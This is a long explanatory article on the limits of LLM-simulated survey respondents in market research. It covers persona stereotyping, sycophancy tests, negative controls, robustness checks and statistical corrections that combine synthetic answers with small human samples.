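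When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer included the phrase "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person's views on immigration may have nothing to do with eyesight. In a product test, a persona like this might produce comments about raised lettering on the bottle when a real blind customer cares more about the price.

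Wang and colleagues also describe flattening, in which a model makes a group's members all sound alike. For example, the models often gave non-binary personas the same complaint about people ignoring their pronouns, while real non-binary participants described more varied experiences. The researchers attribute flattening to training that rewards the most likely text.

The researchers connect these errors to a history of other people speaking for disabled and minority groups. For example, carers have sometimes campaigned for medical treatment for autism when autistic people wanted practical accommodations and less stigma. A company that consults synthetic customers could repeat this mistake while believing it had listened to real ones.

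Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers a little closer to how Black participants described themselves. For brainstorming, personas based on hobbies or pets gave at least as many different ideas as demographic ones, so a firm that only wants variety can leave race and gender out.

### What happens to market segments

Firms divide a market into segments so they can design and advertise products differently for each. If the cleaning firm believed the panel in the first table, it would advertise the tablet to young city-dwellers and send only the spray to rural shops. The 45% of older rural shoppers who prefer the tablet would never see it. Sales figures would then seem to confirm the panel's answer, because nearly everyone who bought the tablet would be young and urban.

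The firm would also miss differences within each segment. Some older shoppers have stiff hands and can't open a foil packet, while others would be glad not to carry heavy bottles, and the firm can't tell them apart by age and location.

More detailed personas may not solve this. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that a list of fixed traits describes people poorly because they behave differently in different situations. A shopper might buy the cheapest cleaner before payday and a nicer one before guests arrive. Under two assumptions, they prove that fixed personas can't reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that is specific to that population and its circumstances. A firm could describe the occasion in the prompt, but it would first need to know which occasions matter to its customers.

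### When a stereotype is useful

A stereotype can still be true on average, and a firm choosing between broad segments may only need the average. In the European study, Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people who matched the persona, and GPT-5-mini's correlated at 0.55, while real people's own answers correlated at only 0.44. A single synthetic answer was therefore a better guide to the typical person with a given profile than a single real answer.

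A few real people would be enough to close the gap. Based on the published figures, the average answer of two people with the same profile would correlate with the typical answer at about 0.57, and the average of three people at about 0.65. However, even two people who match on 31 facts are hard to find, while a model can answer for any profile.

The correlations fell to 0.28 and 0.26 when the comparison was with the particular person behind each persona. We would expect about that if the models could predict only the typical answer, since 0.59 × 0.44 is 0.26.

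Suchecki and Florès conclude that synthetic respondents can help compare broad segments but not people within a segment. The music study suggests caution even with broad segments, because the models got the size of many differences wrong and the direction of some. A correlation also doesn't show whether the models exaggerate differences. The cleaning firm could use a panel to decide which groups to recruit for its human test, but it shouldn't use the panel to estimate how much those groups differ.

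### Two hours of conversation

The best-known evidence that models can do better with individuals is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a model each person's full transcript and asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey. The model chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. People who took the survey again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, so the model's accuracy was about 85% of people's own consistency. When the model was given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, that figure was 71%. Using interviews also reduced the differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups.

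The 85% and the Columbia study's 0.20 measure different things. One is a ratio of matching answers, and the other is a correlation between people. Park and colleagues did report correlations as well, but Peng and colleagues point out that these run across the questions for each person, whereas theirs run across the people for each question. An invented example shows how much this matters:

| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | Ann | Ben | Cara | Every twin |
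|---|---|---|---|---|
| I like a clean kitchen | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| I would pay double for a better cleaner | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Refilling a bottle is easy | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

All three twins give identical answers. Across the questions, these answers have a correlation of 1 with Ann's and 0.87 with Ben's and Cara's. The correlations are high because everyone likes a clean kitchen and almost nobody wants to pay double. But the twins' answers don't show who finds refilling easier, which the firm would need to know to find its customers.

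This doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies. Interviews raised relative accuracy by 14 points over demographics, while 500 survey answers barely raised accuracy in the Columbia study. The rest of the difference may come from the questions asked. Someone who talks for two hours about family, work and politics reveals a lot about how they would answer a survey on those subjects. The Columbia researchers asked about newer and more varied topics, and a question about a dissolving tablet would be even less related to most people's life stories.

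The interview format may matter less than it first seemed. In the revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, relative accuracy was 83% with interviews, 82% with survey answers and 86% with both, compared with 74% for demographics alone. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) recommends using people's earlier answers to the same survey where possible, because these gave better predictions on new questions, with gains spread more evenly across demographic groups. The cleaning firm would probably learn more from what its customers have said about cleaning than from their childhood memories.

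Richer persona descriptions can also make results worse. Columbia's DAPLab reports that they sometimes push simulated answers in a more progressive direction. Fine-tuning has a mixed record too. In the Columbia study, the fine-tuned model did no better than the ordinary one, and in the laptop study by Brand and colleagues, the model still did not capture how men and women differed after fine-tuning.

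Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a test by Prolific, a survey platform that sells samples of human respondents. The researchers simulated 996 Americans and compared the spread of their answers, including answers to consumer questions, with the spread of real people's answers. Demographic personas had about three times the error of asking the model how the whole population would answer. Adding interview transcripts halved the loss of variety but still did not beat that single question. Asking each persona for the probability of every answer, instead of one choice, cut the error by 35% to 48%. No method was as accurate as a second sample of people.

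## Which errors can be detected without new human data?

The Prolific researchers could measure their panels' errors by comparing the panels with 996 real people. The cleaning firm has no human answers about its tablet yet, but it can still test its panel on questions whose answers it already knows. For example, two identical products should tie. A panel that fails such tests is unreliable, but one that passes may still be wrong, because a model that consistently overrates refillable products can pass them all.

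### One tablet, two descriptions

As a negative control, the firm can describe its tablet in two ways that mean the same thing and present the descriptions as products A and B. It repeats this with, say, 20 pairs, runs its usual analysis on each and counts the winners, all of which are false positives. The firm could also submit worthless concepts, such as a spray with a "crystal-balanced formula", but real shoppers may like an empty claim too, so identical products make a cleaner test.

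Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that a convincing result is evidence only if such results are rare when there is no effect. The false-positive rate therefore limits how strongly a win can support a hypothesis. Because at most 100% of true hypotheses can pass a screen, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by that rate. If 8 of the 20 identical pairs produce a winner, the false-positive rate is 40%, and a win multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by at most 2.5.

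The control has to go through the same steps as the real test, including any hunt for interesting results. Suppose each look at the data has a 5% chance of showing a difference between identical products. A team that looks at 14 unrelated customer groups and reports the best one will find a difference about half the time:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51

If the firm ran its control only on the overall average, it would measure 5% and miss the problem.

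Ordinary significance tests can fail this control badly. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, asked simulated shoppers whether they would buy sneakers, using 50 paraphrases such as "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers". They split the paraphrases into two sets and tested whether the shoppers preferred one set. Since both sets described sneakers, a standard test should have found a preference about 5% of the time. With 50 shoppers, it found one 50% to 70% of the time for most of the ten Mistral and Qwen models. The highest rate they found was over 80%.

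The standard test counts every shopper as independent evidence, but a word like "trainers" may make all of them slightly keener. Helm and Priebe treat each pair of wordings as one piece of evidence. For each pair, they average the difference between A and B over all shoppers. They then randomly swap the A and B labels within pairs many times, and count the result as significant only if no more than 5% of these shuffles give an overall difference at least as large as the real one. This brought false positives back to roughly 5%.

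The firm needs many wordings for this test. Five pairs allow only 32 arrangements of the labels, and the real one and its mirror image always count as extreme, so even the most lopsided result has a p-value of 2/32, or about 6%, and misses the 5% level. For the same money, adding wordings also helps more than adding repeats. With Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model and 50 shoppers, asking 20 wordings five times each always detected the model's preference between sneakers and boots, while asking five wordings 20 times each detected it about half the time.

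A result that passes this test probably doesn't depend on the exact wording, but it may still depend on the model. For example, answers from Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model favored sneakers, while those from Qwen's model of the same size favored boots.

### Is it still the same shopper?

Another negative control tests whether the product shown changes the shopper's income. The firm shows the same persona the $12 tablet in one conversation and the $4 spray in another, and in each asks what the household earns. A real person's income doesn't depend on which product they have just seen, but a model fills in whatever the persona leaves out, and may infer that someone considering a $12 tablet is well off. The firm would then be comparing rich tablet shoppers with poorer spray shoppers.

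Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, found shifts of this kind in models from several developers. Their personas started with only an age and a sex. Each one read a statement that leaned towards one answer to a political question, then answered questions about traits such as race, citizenship and party. The mix of traits changed with the statement. They measured the change as:

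drift = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of |share after version A − share after version B|

If 40% of the firm's personas report a high income after seeing the tablet and 25% do after seeing the spray, the drift is 0.15. Chance alone will make the drift slightly greater than zero, so the firm should compare the 0.15 with the drift between two runs of the same version.

Writing the missing traits into the persona can reduce the drift or make it worse, depending on which traits are added. In the political test, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse in several models, while adding answers to questions closely related to the topic reduced it. Low drift can also mislead a firm that asks about the wrong trait. When Lin and colleagues simulated conversations about books, some models' demographic answers hardly moved even though the personas were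 still changing in ways that affected the result.

### Reversing the hypothesis

The firm can test for sycophancy by running three versions of its prompt. In the first, the team says it expects the tablet to beat the spray. In the second, it says it expects the tablet to lose, and in the third it gives no expectation. If the panel's preference follows the stated expectation, the result reflects what the team expects rather than what consumers would prefer.

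The pre-test should also reverse facts in the product description. Ratings should fall when "leaves no streaks" becomes "leaves streaks". *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2026) describes a test by Schröder and colleagues, who made small wording changes that altered the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their judgments, but the models rated the original and reworded scenarios almost identically. A panel like that would easily pass the first test because its ratings barely respond to rewording, even when the meaning changes.

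Hiding the hypothesis doesn't always prevent sycophancy, because a product description with a phrase like "ends plastic waste" can still reveal the answer the team hopes for. The model may also overrate the tablet equally under all three prompts, in which case comparing them won't reveal the error.

### One label, both tests

Suppose the cleaning firm wants to test the claim that printing "Cuts plastic waste by 90%" on the label raises the tablet's average purchase intent by at least 0.2. (All numbers here are invented.) It shows 300 personas the plain label and the new one, and explains in the prompt that the team hopes the new label will make the tablet more appealing. Average intent is 3.5 for the plain label and 3.9 for the new one, so the claim passes.

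For the negative control, the firm writes 20 pairs of plain labels that differ only in wording and randomly calls one label in each pair "new". It keeps the same personas, prompt and pass mark. The "new" label wins by at least 0.2 in 9 of the 20 pairs, a false-positive rate of 45%. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 66%. At 45%, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at most 2.2.

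Next, the firm changes what the prompt says about the real labels:

| What the prompt says | Plain label | New label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team hopes the new label will help | 3.5 | 3.9 | +0.4 |
| The team fears the new label will put people off | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| Nothing about the team's expectations | 3.5 | 3.6 | +0.1 |

Most of the original difference came from the prompt. To check whether the remaining difference of 0.1 is meaningful, the firm repeats the negative control with the neutral prompt. The "new" label scores at least 0.1 higher in 6 of the 20 pairs and at least 0.2 higher in only one, so a difference of 0.1 is not unusual.

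The firm now has no good evidence for or against the claim, so it should treat the label as untested, not rejected. The hopeful prompt in the first control also mattered. If the firm had run only the neutral control, it would have found one false positive in 20 and trusted the +0.4.

### Taking the persona away

A firm that pays for detailed personas should check what they contribute by ranking its ten ideas four times, using the full personas, demographics only, a single generic shopper and no persona. If all four rankings are the same, the personas have not changed the result, and the answers from all 300 amount to a single opinion from the model.

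If the ranking changes, the firm still can't tell which version is right. In the Amazon study of A/B tests, Benomar and Perelli predicted which version of a page would win more subscriptions. The predictions were right 80% of the time with full personas based on customers' behaviour, 65% with no persona, 40% with a single generic shopper and 30% with demographic personas. In the Colgate-Palmolive study, by contrast, adding demographics turned a poor ranking into a good one. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two open models with American answers to the World Values Survey. Personas gave no clear overall improvement and often made the match worse. Results for most questions hardly changed, but a few changed a lot.

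When a firm removes one trait from a persona, another trait can take its place, so the firm might see no change and wrongly conclude that the first trait had never mattered. When Suchecki and Florès hid the most influential fact about each persona, the remaining facts explained 58% as much of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers on income redistribution as the full persona had. For answers on whether to admit immigrants, the figure stayed at about 100% when they hid three facts in turn.

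A more precise test is to change one detail of the persona, such as "woman" to "man", and ask again. If the rating of a bathroom spray jumps by a full point, the model is probably relying on a stereotype. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran this test on their simulated Lithuanian employees. Changing a persona's role between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the gap of 0.46 among real people. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 in people, and changing gender moved them by only 0.06.

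Despite those good results, the same panels failed in other ways. A statistical model trained on the synthetic answers predicted real employees' answers less accurately than guessing the average did. The synthetic data also showed statistically significant effects on four of seven indirect paths (one attitude influencing another through a third) where the human data showed none. Some of those effects may be real but too small to detect in a survey of only 263 employees.

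### 252 versions of one study

Anyone who builds a synthetic panel has to choose a model, a temperature, a prompt and a rating scale. Cummins tested how much such choices matter by simulating 85 people who had completed two psychology questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on gut feelings about racial groups. The study combined nine models, several temperature or reasoning settings, three levels of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions into 252 defensible configurations.

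The two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people. Across the synthetic versions, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 came closest to the human result, at 0.24, but its correlation was 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

No configuration was best at everything. Those that ranked people more accurately on the questionnaires tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the questionnaires. Cummins also repeated part of *Out of One, Many*, the study that introduced silicon sampling, in 66 configurations. The original found a correlation of 0.72 between the human and synthetic patterns of association. Across the 66 configurations, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so the choice of configuration could have made the same method look mediocre or excellent. The configuration that did best in this replication was among the worse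 ones in Cummins's first study.

The first study makes the problem look somewhat larger than it is, because a sample of 85 people is an imprecise benchmark. When Cummins split them into random halves, one half's correlation differed from the other's by a median of 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the synthetic versions. On average, only 45% of configurations came closer to one half than the other half did, but at least one did so in 99.7% of splits. Someone who tries every configuration and reports the best can therefore almost always claim to have beaten a human sample, which is why a firm should choose its configuration before seeing any results.

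Choosing the best configuration on old data may not help either. Cummins picked the configuration that matched half of the 85 people almost perfectly, with an error of 0.003, but its error on the other half was 0.381. The same procedure worked much better in the second study, which had 500 people.

The cleaning firm could choose two models, three wordings, two temperatures and two rating scales in advance, run all 24 combinations and report every ranking. It should also vary the order and labels of the answer options, since *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that these affect models' survey answers. If the tablet makes the top two in 22 of the 24 rankings, the result is at least stable. If it does so in only 11, the result depends largely on the settings. Even if all 24 rankings of the ten ideas were random, a manager who favored the tablet would have a 99.5% chance of finding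 at least one that put it in the top two.

How stable a result has to be depends on its use. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that guidance for policy needs a stricter audit than an exploratory study, and that researchers should list the choices they did not vary. A firm may need to know only the direction of an effect, not its size. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) compares GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on direction and size separately. With all three models, simulated clients preferred changing both the payment and liability terms of a contract to changing the liability terms alone. This agreement suggests that the direction does not depend on which of the three models is used, but the models may share the same mistake.

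### Has the model seen the answer?

A vendor may show that its panel reproduced well-known studies, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy if those studies were in the model's training data. The easiest check is to prompt the model to recall them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models could recite at most 4.7% of their questionnaire's items word for word, and that reciting more was not associated with matching people better. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 about a published experiment on climate attitudes. It recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts but failed to reproduce the key published figure. Recognising a study is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned its results, and failing to recite them is also weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can absorb a finding without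 being able to quote it.

The firm can instead change the products, prices and names in a known study and see whether the effect still appears. The Columbia twins would have failed this test, since they strongly favoured a preselected option in a classic experiment but not in a new one. If the effect does appear, the model is probably not just repeating the known result, although the altered study may still resemble dozens of others in its training data.

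Studies published after the model's training ended are a stronger test, and Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend them. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites an even stricter benchmark, in which models predict the results of a megastudy before they are public. The models can't copy the answers, but if a new experiment repeats an old finding, they can predict its result from earlier studies in their training data. A model that does this may still fail to predict how shoppers will react to an unfamiliar tablet.

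### When "no effect" would also have passed

Vendors also like to show that their panels match effects measured in people. Shao and colleagues point out that many human effects are so small that a model could match them by not reacting at all. Researchers often count a match if the synthetic and human effects differ by less than a chosen margin, after allowing for uncertainty. A prediction of exactly zero passes whenever:

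|human effect| + 1.645 × its standard error < margin

Suppose an old human test found that a new label raised purchase intent by 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06. For a panel that ignored the label completely, the left side comes to 0.15. This is below a margin of 0.20, so the panel could be counted as matching the human result.

Shao and colleagues applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments in the *Nature* study. With a margin of 0.20, GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects. Predicting "no effect" every time would have matched 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58, so the total of 58 is little evidence that GPT-4 was responding to the material. The other 16 matches are good evidence that it was, because an equally noisy model that ignored the treatments would be expected to match only about 1.6 of the effects that the zero prediction missed.

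Their test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows how a match on one measure can hide a large error on another. In two experiments, people received a message about how many others supported action on climate change. It barely changed what they intended to do. Sonnet matched three of the four human results on intentions, all of which a prediction of no effect would also have matched. But in one of the experiments, the message raised people's estimates of what others believed and did by 0.351 standard deviations, while Sonnet's estimates rose by only 0.065.

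A buyer can do this calculation before running a simulation, since it needs only the published effect, its standard error and the margin. The buyer should also ask for a test case where people clearly do react. If raising the tablet's price from $12 to $30 leaves its ratings unchanged, the panel is not responding to price, even if it has matched other results. A fall in the ratings would show only that the panel responds in the right direction; the size of the fall could still be badly wrong.

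### Holding back the best products

Some firms train a statistical model on past ratings and use it to score new ideas. They usually validate it by hiding a random part of the data and predicting it from the rest. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, show that a model can do well on this test and still predict poorly for items with higher or lower ratings than those it was trained on. They converted descriptions of 777 diseases into embeddings and trained a regression to predict how severe people thought each disease was. When they hid a random third of the diseases, the predictions correlated at about 0.7 with the real ratings. When they hid the most or least severe third instead, the predictions were poor and sometimes put the groups in the wrong order.

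A random third contains diseases similar to those in the training data, so the model can estimate a rating between ones it has already seen. It can't do this for a disease more severe than any in the training data. In another of the researchers' tests, prompts containing little more than each trial's number in an experiment predicted people's brain activity with a typical correlation of about 0.6, only because activity in neighbouring trials was similar. The correlation fell to zero when the researchers hid the extremes.

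These results come from regressions on embeddings, not from personas answering questions, so they don't carry over directly to an ordinary synthetic panel. But a firm that trains or fine-tunes a model on its own data can easily run the same check. If the cleaning firm has ratings for 60 past products, it can hide the 20 that shoppers liked best, train on the other 40 and see whether the model scores the hidden 20 higher than those 40. If the model scores them as average, it would probably do the same to a new product that shoppers would like more than anything the firm has sold.

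## What can a small human sample detect and correct?

A model that overrates refillable products can pass every check that relies on old answers, but surveying a few dozen real shoppers would reveal the error. If shoppers' ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a random sample of just over 30 gives the cleaning firm an 80% chance of detecting that its synthetic average is off by half a point. The same chance of detecting an error of 0.1 points requires nearly 800 shoppers. Whether the firm can also correct the error depends on its cause.

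### The wrong customers or the wrong answers

Tigre and Souto turn their distinction between the wrong customers and the wrong answers into a formula. As the synthetic average minus the real one, the error is:

error = Σ (panel share − customer share) × real average + Σ panel share × (synthetic average − real average)

Each sum runs over the different types of customer. Suppose the cleaning firm's tablet gets these ratings:

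| | Share of customers | Share of panel | Real average | Synthetic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 40% | 70% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 35 and over | 60% | 30% | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Real customers would give the tablet 3.12 on average, and the panel gives it 3.70. The panel's wrong age mix accounts for 0.24 of the 0.58 error and its wrong answers for 0.34. If the firm weights the age groups correctly, the panel's average falls to 3.40. An error of 0.28 remains because the model's ratings are too high in both groups.

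A firm that copies its personas from real customers gets the mix of customers right, so nearly all of its error is of the second kind, wrong answers. Tigre and Souto checked this on data in which Falcon-40B, an older open model, played real participants in a 2016 US election survey and rated how warmly they felt towards the two main parties. Wrong answers accounted for about 97% of the error.

### Three checks, cheapest first

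Tigre and Souto's cheapest check, profile overlap, needs only customer records. A statistical model tries to tell the panel's profiles from those of real customers, and its estimates provide a weight for each synthetic shopper that brings the panel into line with the customer base. The firm then works out how many equally weighted shoppers the panel is worth:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

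If only 10 of 100 synthetic shoppers are rural but half of the firm's customers are, matching the panel to the customers gives each rural shopper a weight of 5 and each urban shopper a weight of 0.56. The weighted panel has an effective size of 36 shoppers. Tigre and Souto would continue if the effective size is more than 10% of the panel, proceed cautiously between 1% and 10%, and stop below 1%.

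Next, the firm runs the same personas through two or more models and compares how they rank customer segments. Tigre and Souto are satisfied if the lowest rank correlation between any two models is above 0.80, and stop if it is below 0.50. But models can agree because they share errors, as they did in the Silicon Valley survey. In the election data, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B all ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans in the same order for warmth towards the Democratic Party. Yet they put Democrats' average warmth at 90, 84 and 55 out of 100, when the real figure was 73. Matching orders are also weak evidence with only three groups, since two random rankings match one time in six.

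The last check needs real people. For each segment, the firm compares people's ratings with those of their synthetic counterparts:

calibration slope = covariance of real and synthetic ratings ÷ variance of synthetic ratings

The slope shows how much higher real ratings are, on average, when the synthetic rating is one point higher. At a slope of 1, differences between real shoppers are as large as those between synthetic ones, and at 0.5 they are half as large. A negative slope means that people with higher synthetic ratings tend to give the product lower real ratings. Tigre and Souto accept slopes from 0.5 to 1.5.

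The ratings can be wrong even when the slope is 1. If the panel adds 0.6 to everyone's rating, the slope is still 1, so the firm also has to compare the averages.

### One survey, three verdicts

Tigre and Souto illustrate the checks with an invented company that is launching a biodegradable cleaning product. The effective size of its panel is 15% of the total, which is enough. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini rank the segments similarly, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.87, but the lowest falls just short of 0.80 and calls for caution. The company then surveys 200 customers:

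| Segment | Calibration slope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 25–34, urban | 1.12 | Trust |
| Men aged 35–44, suburban | 0.73 | Correct |
| Women aged 55 and over, rural | 0.48 | Walk away |

The company can use the synthetic answers for the young urban women as they are. It should try to correct the answers for the suburban men and rely on its survey alone for the older rural women.

The paper's rules don't fully settle these verdicts. The slopes of 0.73 and 1.12 both fall in the accepted range, but the paper has no clear rule for when such a slope means "trust" and when it means "correct". For slopes outside the range, the main text says to abandon the segment, but a summary table reserves that for slopes with the wrong sign. Under the table's rule, the company might still correct the older rural women's answers. Tigre and Souto call the thresholds "operational defaults", and their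 simulations don't test them.

The survey is also too small to reliably distinguish a segment the company should correct from one it should abandon. Suppose each segment supplied a third of the 200 people, and real and synthetic ratings had a correlation of 0.4 within each segment. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.21 to 0.75 for the slope of 0.48, and from about 0.32 to 1.14 for the slope of 0.73.

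The result also depends on how the firm draws its segments. When Tigre and Souto divided the election participants by age, Falcon-40B's slopes ran from 0.61 to 0.98, and every group passed. When they divided them by party, the model had underrated Democrats' warmth towards the Democratic Party by 19 points and overrated Republicans' warmth towards it by 3. The cleaning firm could likewise check its panel by age and miss an error that depends on whether people already refill their bottles.

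### Subtracting the model's error

Prediction-powered inference uses a sample of real people to measure a model's average error and then subtracts it. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, set out the calculation:

corrected average = synthetic average − average of (synthetic answer − real answer)

Suppose 10,000 synthetic shoppers give the firm's new floor cleaner an average rating of 4.2. The firm also asks 200 real people to rate it and has the model answer as each of them. The real ratings average 0.5 lower than the model's ratings for the same people, so the corrected average is 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7.

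The synthetic answers can be used to adjust the 200 people's own average for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that average is 3.6, and their synthetic counterparts averaged 4.1. The model rated the floor cleaner 0.1 lower for these 200 than for the full 10,000, which suggests that the shoppers in the sample are slightly less keen than usual. The correction therefore adds 0.1, giving 3.7. The synthetic answers contribute only this difference, so the result would still be 3.7 if the model had rated everything a full point higher.

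If the model is poor at telling keen shoppers from reluctant ones, this adjustment is mostly noise. An improved version, PPI++, therefore multiplies it by a weight between 0 and 1:

corrected average = real average + weight × (synthetic average of the 10,000 − synthetic average of the 200)

A weight of 1 gives 3.7 again, a weight of 0.2 gives 3.62, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. With many synthetic answers, the best weight is the calibration slope, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Tigre and Souto's cut-off therefore seems too strict for a firm that only wants an average. With a slope of 0.48, the firm could give the model about half weight instead of abandoning it.

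### Eight extra people

How much the firm saves depends on the correlation between people's answers and those of their synthetic counterparts. With the best weight and practically unlimited synthetic answers:

equivalent number of people = real people ÷ (1 − correlation²)

| Correlation | What 200 real people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

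The Columbia digital twins had an average correlation of about 0.20 with their human counterparts. At that level, adding thousands of synthetic answers to a sample of 200 people provides as much information as eight more interviews. Giving the synthetic answers full weight would make the estimate less precise. If real and synthetic ratings were equally spread out, the 200 interviews would then provide only as much information as 125.

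Ye and Yoganarasimhan point out that an accurate model can still be useless here. If it gives every shopper the same rating, even one that exactly matches the real average, it can't show whether the 200 people were unusually keen.

PPI++ reduced the mean squared error by 3.6% on 68 questions from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, with answers from GPT-4o, and by 1.5% on 133 questions from a 2024 US election survey, with answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These reductions are like adding seven and three people, respectively, to a sample of 200. The best weight for the model's answers was zero on 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133.

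Gains have been small elsewhere too. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposed treating human answers as the gold standard and model predictions as possibly useful extra information. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, the combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions.

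Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used GPT-4o mini and three small open models to estimate Americans' daily calorie intake and their average answers to two opinion questions. The uncorrected estimates were off by an average of 35% to 86%, depending on the method. A correction based on 100 people reduced the error to between 3% and 5%.

But the best weights averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the corrected estimates were mostly the 100 people's own averages. The best combination of question and method was equivalent to adding 14% more people to those 100, and the others were equivalent to adding at most 6% more.

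Tigre and Souto found a similar problem in an earlier version of their correction. It seemed to work very well, but they later noticed that the term for the model's error cancelled out of the formula, so the good results came from the human answers. A firm that buys a mixture of real and synthetic data should therefore ask how the mixture compares with the real data alone, rather than with the synthetic data alone.

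All of these tests used models that are now well behind the best. Better predictions would raise the correlation, but only as far as people's own test–retest reliability allows.

### One correction for everyone

A correction that is right on average can make some groups' figures worse. Suppose the model overrates the floor cleaner by 0.9 among shoppers under 35 and by 0.1 among older ones, and the two groups are the same size. The average error is 0.5, so the firm subtracts 0.5 from every synthetic rating. The younger group's figure is now 0.4 too high, and the older group's is 0.4 too low, four times its original error. The gap between the groups is still wrong by 0.8.

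Krsteski and colleagues saw this in the calorie estimates. They applied a single correction to a model they had fine-tuned on earlier answers, then checked the error in seven groups. It fell in six, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

The firm can instead correct each segment separately, but then it needs enough real people in each one. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 200 people gives a 95% interval of about ±0.14 for the mean rating. Splitting that sample into two equal segments widens the interval to about ±0.20 for each.

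### The customers who don't reply

The correction also assumes that the 200 people and the 10,000 profiles represent the same population. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, the model's bias cancels because both synthetic averages estimate the same population figure. In practice, people who answer surveys often differ from those who don't.

Say the firm invites 1,000 customers. Half of them would rate the floor cleaner 4 and half would rate it 2, so the true average is 3.0. If 40% of the keen customers reply but only 10% of the others do, the firm gets 200 replies of 4 and 50 of 2, an average of 3.6.

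The firm can correct this if its records show which customers tend to reply. For example, the keen customers may be the ones who already buy refills. The firm can then count each of their replies 2.5 times and each reply from the other customers 10 times, which brings the average back to 3.0. But if nothing in the records separates the two groups, the firm can't know that it needs to make this correction.

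Tigre and Souto's own correction combines such weights with predictions of each person's answer. It requires a record of everyone the firm invited, including those who never replied, so a company that has only bought 200 responses from a panel provider cannot use it. In their simulations, the average error stayed small as long as either the weights or the predictions came from a correct model, but the confidence intervals were sometimes too narrow.

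The correction failed when people's decision to reply depended on the rating itself. The 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. Tigre and Souto also took real answers about whether people would buy groceries at various prices and hid some of them depending on the answer. The corrected purchase rate was off by only 1.8 percentage points, but the interval contained the true rate 4% of the time. An ordinary survey would have this bias too, but a firm that has corrected its data may be less likely to look for it.

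### A correction for each product

The real people also have to answer the question the firm is asking. Tigre and Souto found that one set of digital twins, run on GPT-4.1-mini, had a correlation of 0.86 with people on grocery purchases but only about 0.39 on a classic reasoning puzzle. The cleaning firm therefore can't measure an error of 0.5 on its floor cleaner and subtract it from the tablet's rating, because a model validated on one question may not be accurate on another.

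This greatly limits the correction's use for screening. To correct the ratings of all ten product ideas, the firm would have to show every idea to real people, which is the expense it was trying to avoid. The method is better suited to the next stage, when the firm tests its two finalists and wants a slightly more precise answer. Even there, Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate a model's bias would be just as happy with the human data alone.

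### Where the money should go

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extends these methods to randomized experiments, such as a comparison of two labels. The researcher observes real outcomes for some participants and has model predictions for all of them. Under the paper's conditions, estimates of the label's average effect are unbiased no matter how poor the predictions are.

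Such savings matter most for small effects. Detecting these often takes thousands of participants, as van Loon and Kanopka note in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026). Their software, *mixedsubjects* (2026), offers seven ways to estimate an effect and calculates how to divide a budget between human participants and model predictions.

For a simple average, one can do this by hand. The best number of synthetic answers per real person is:

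√[correlation² ÷ (1 − correlation²) × cost of a real answer ÷ cost of a synthetic answer]

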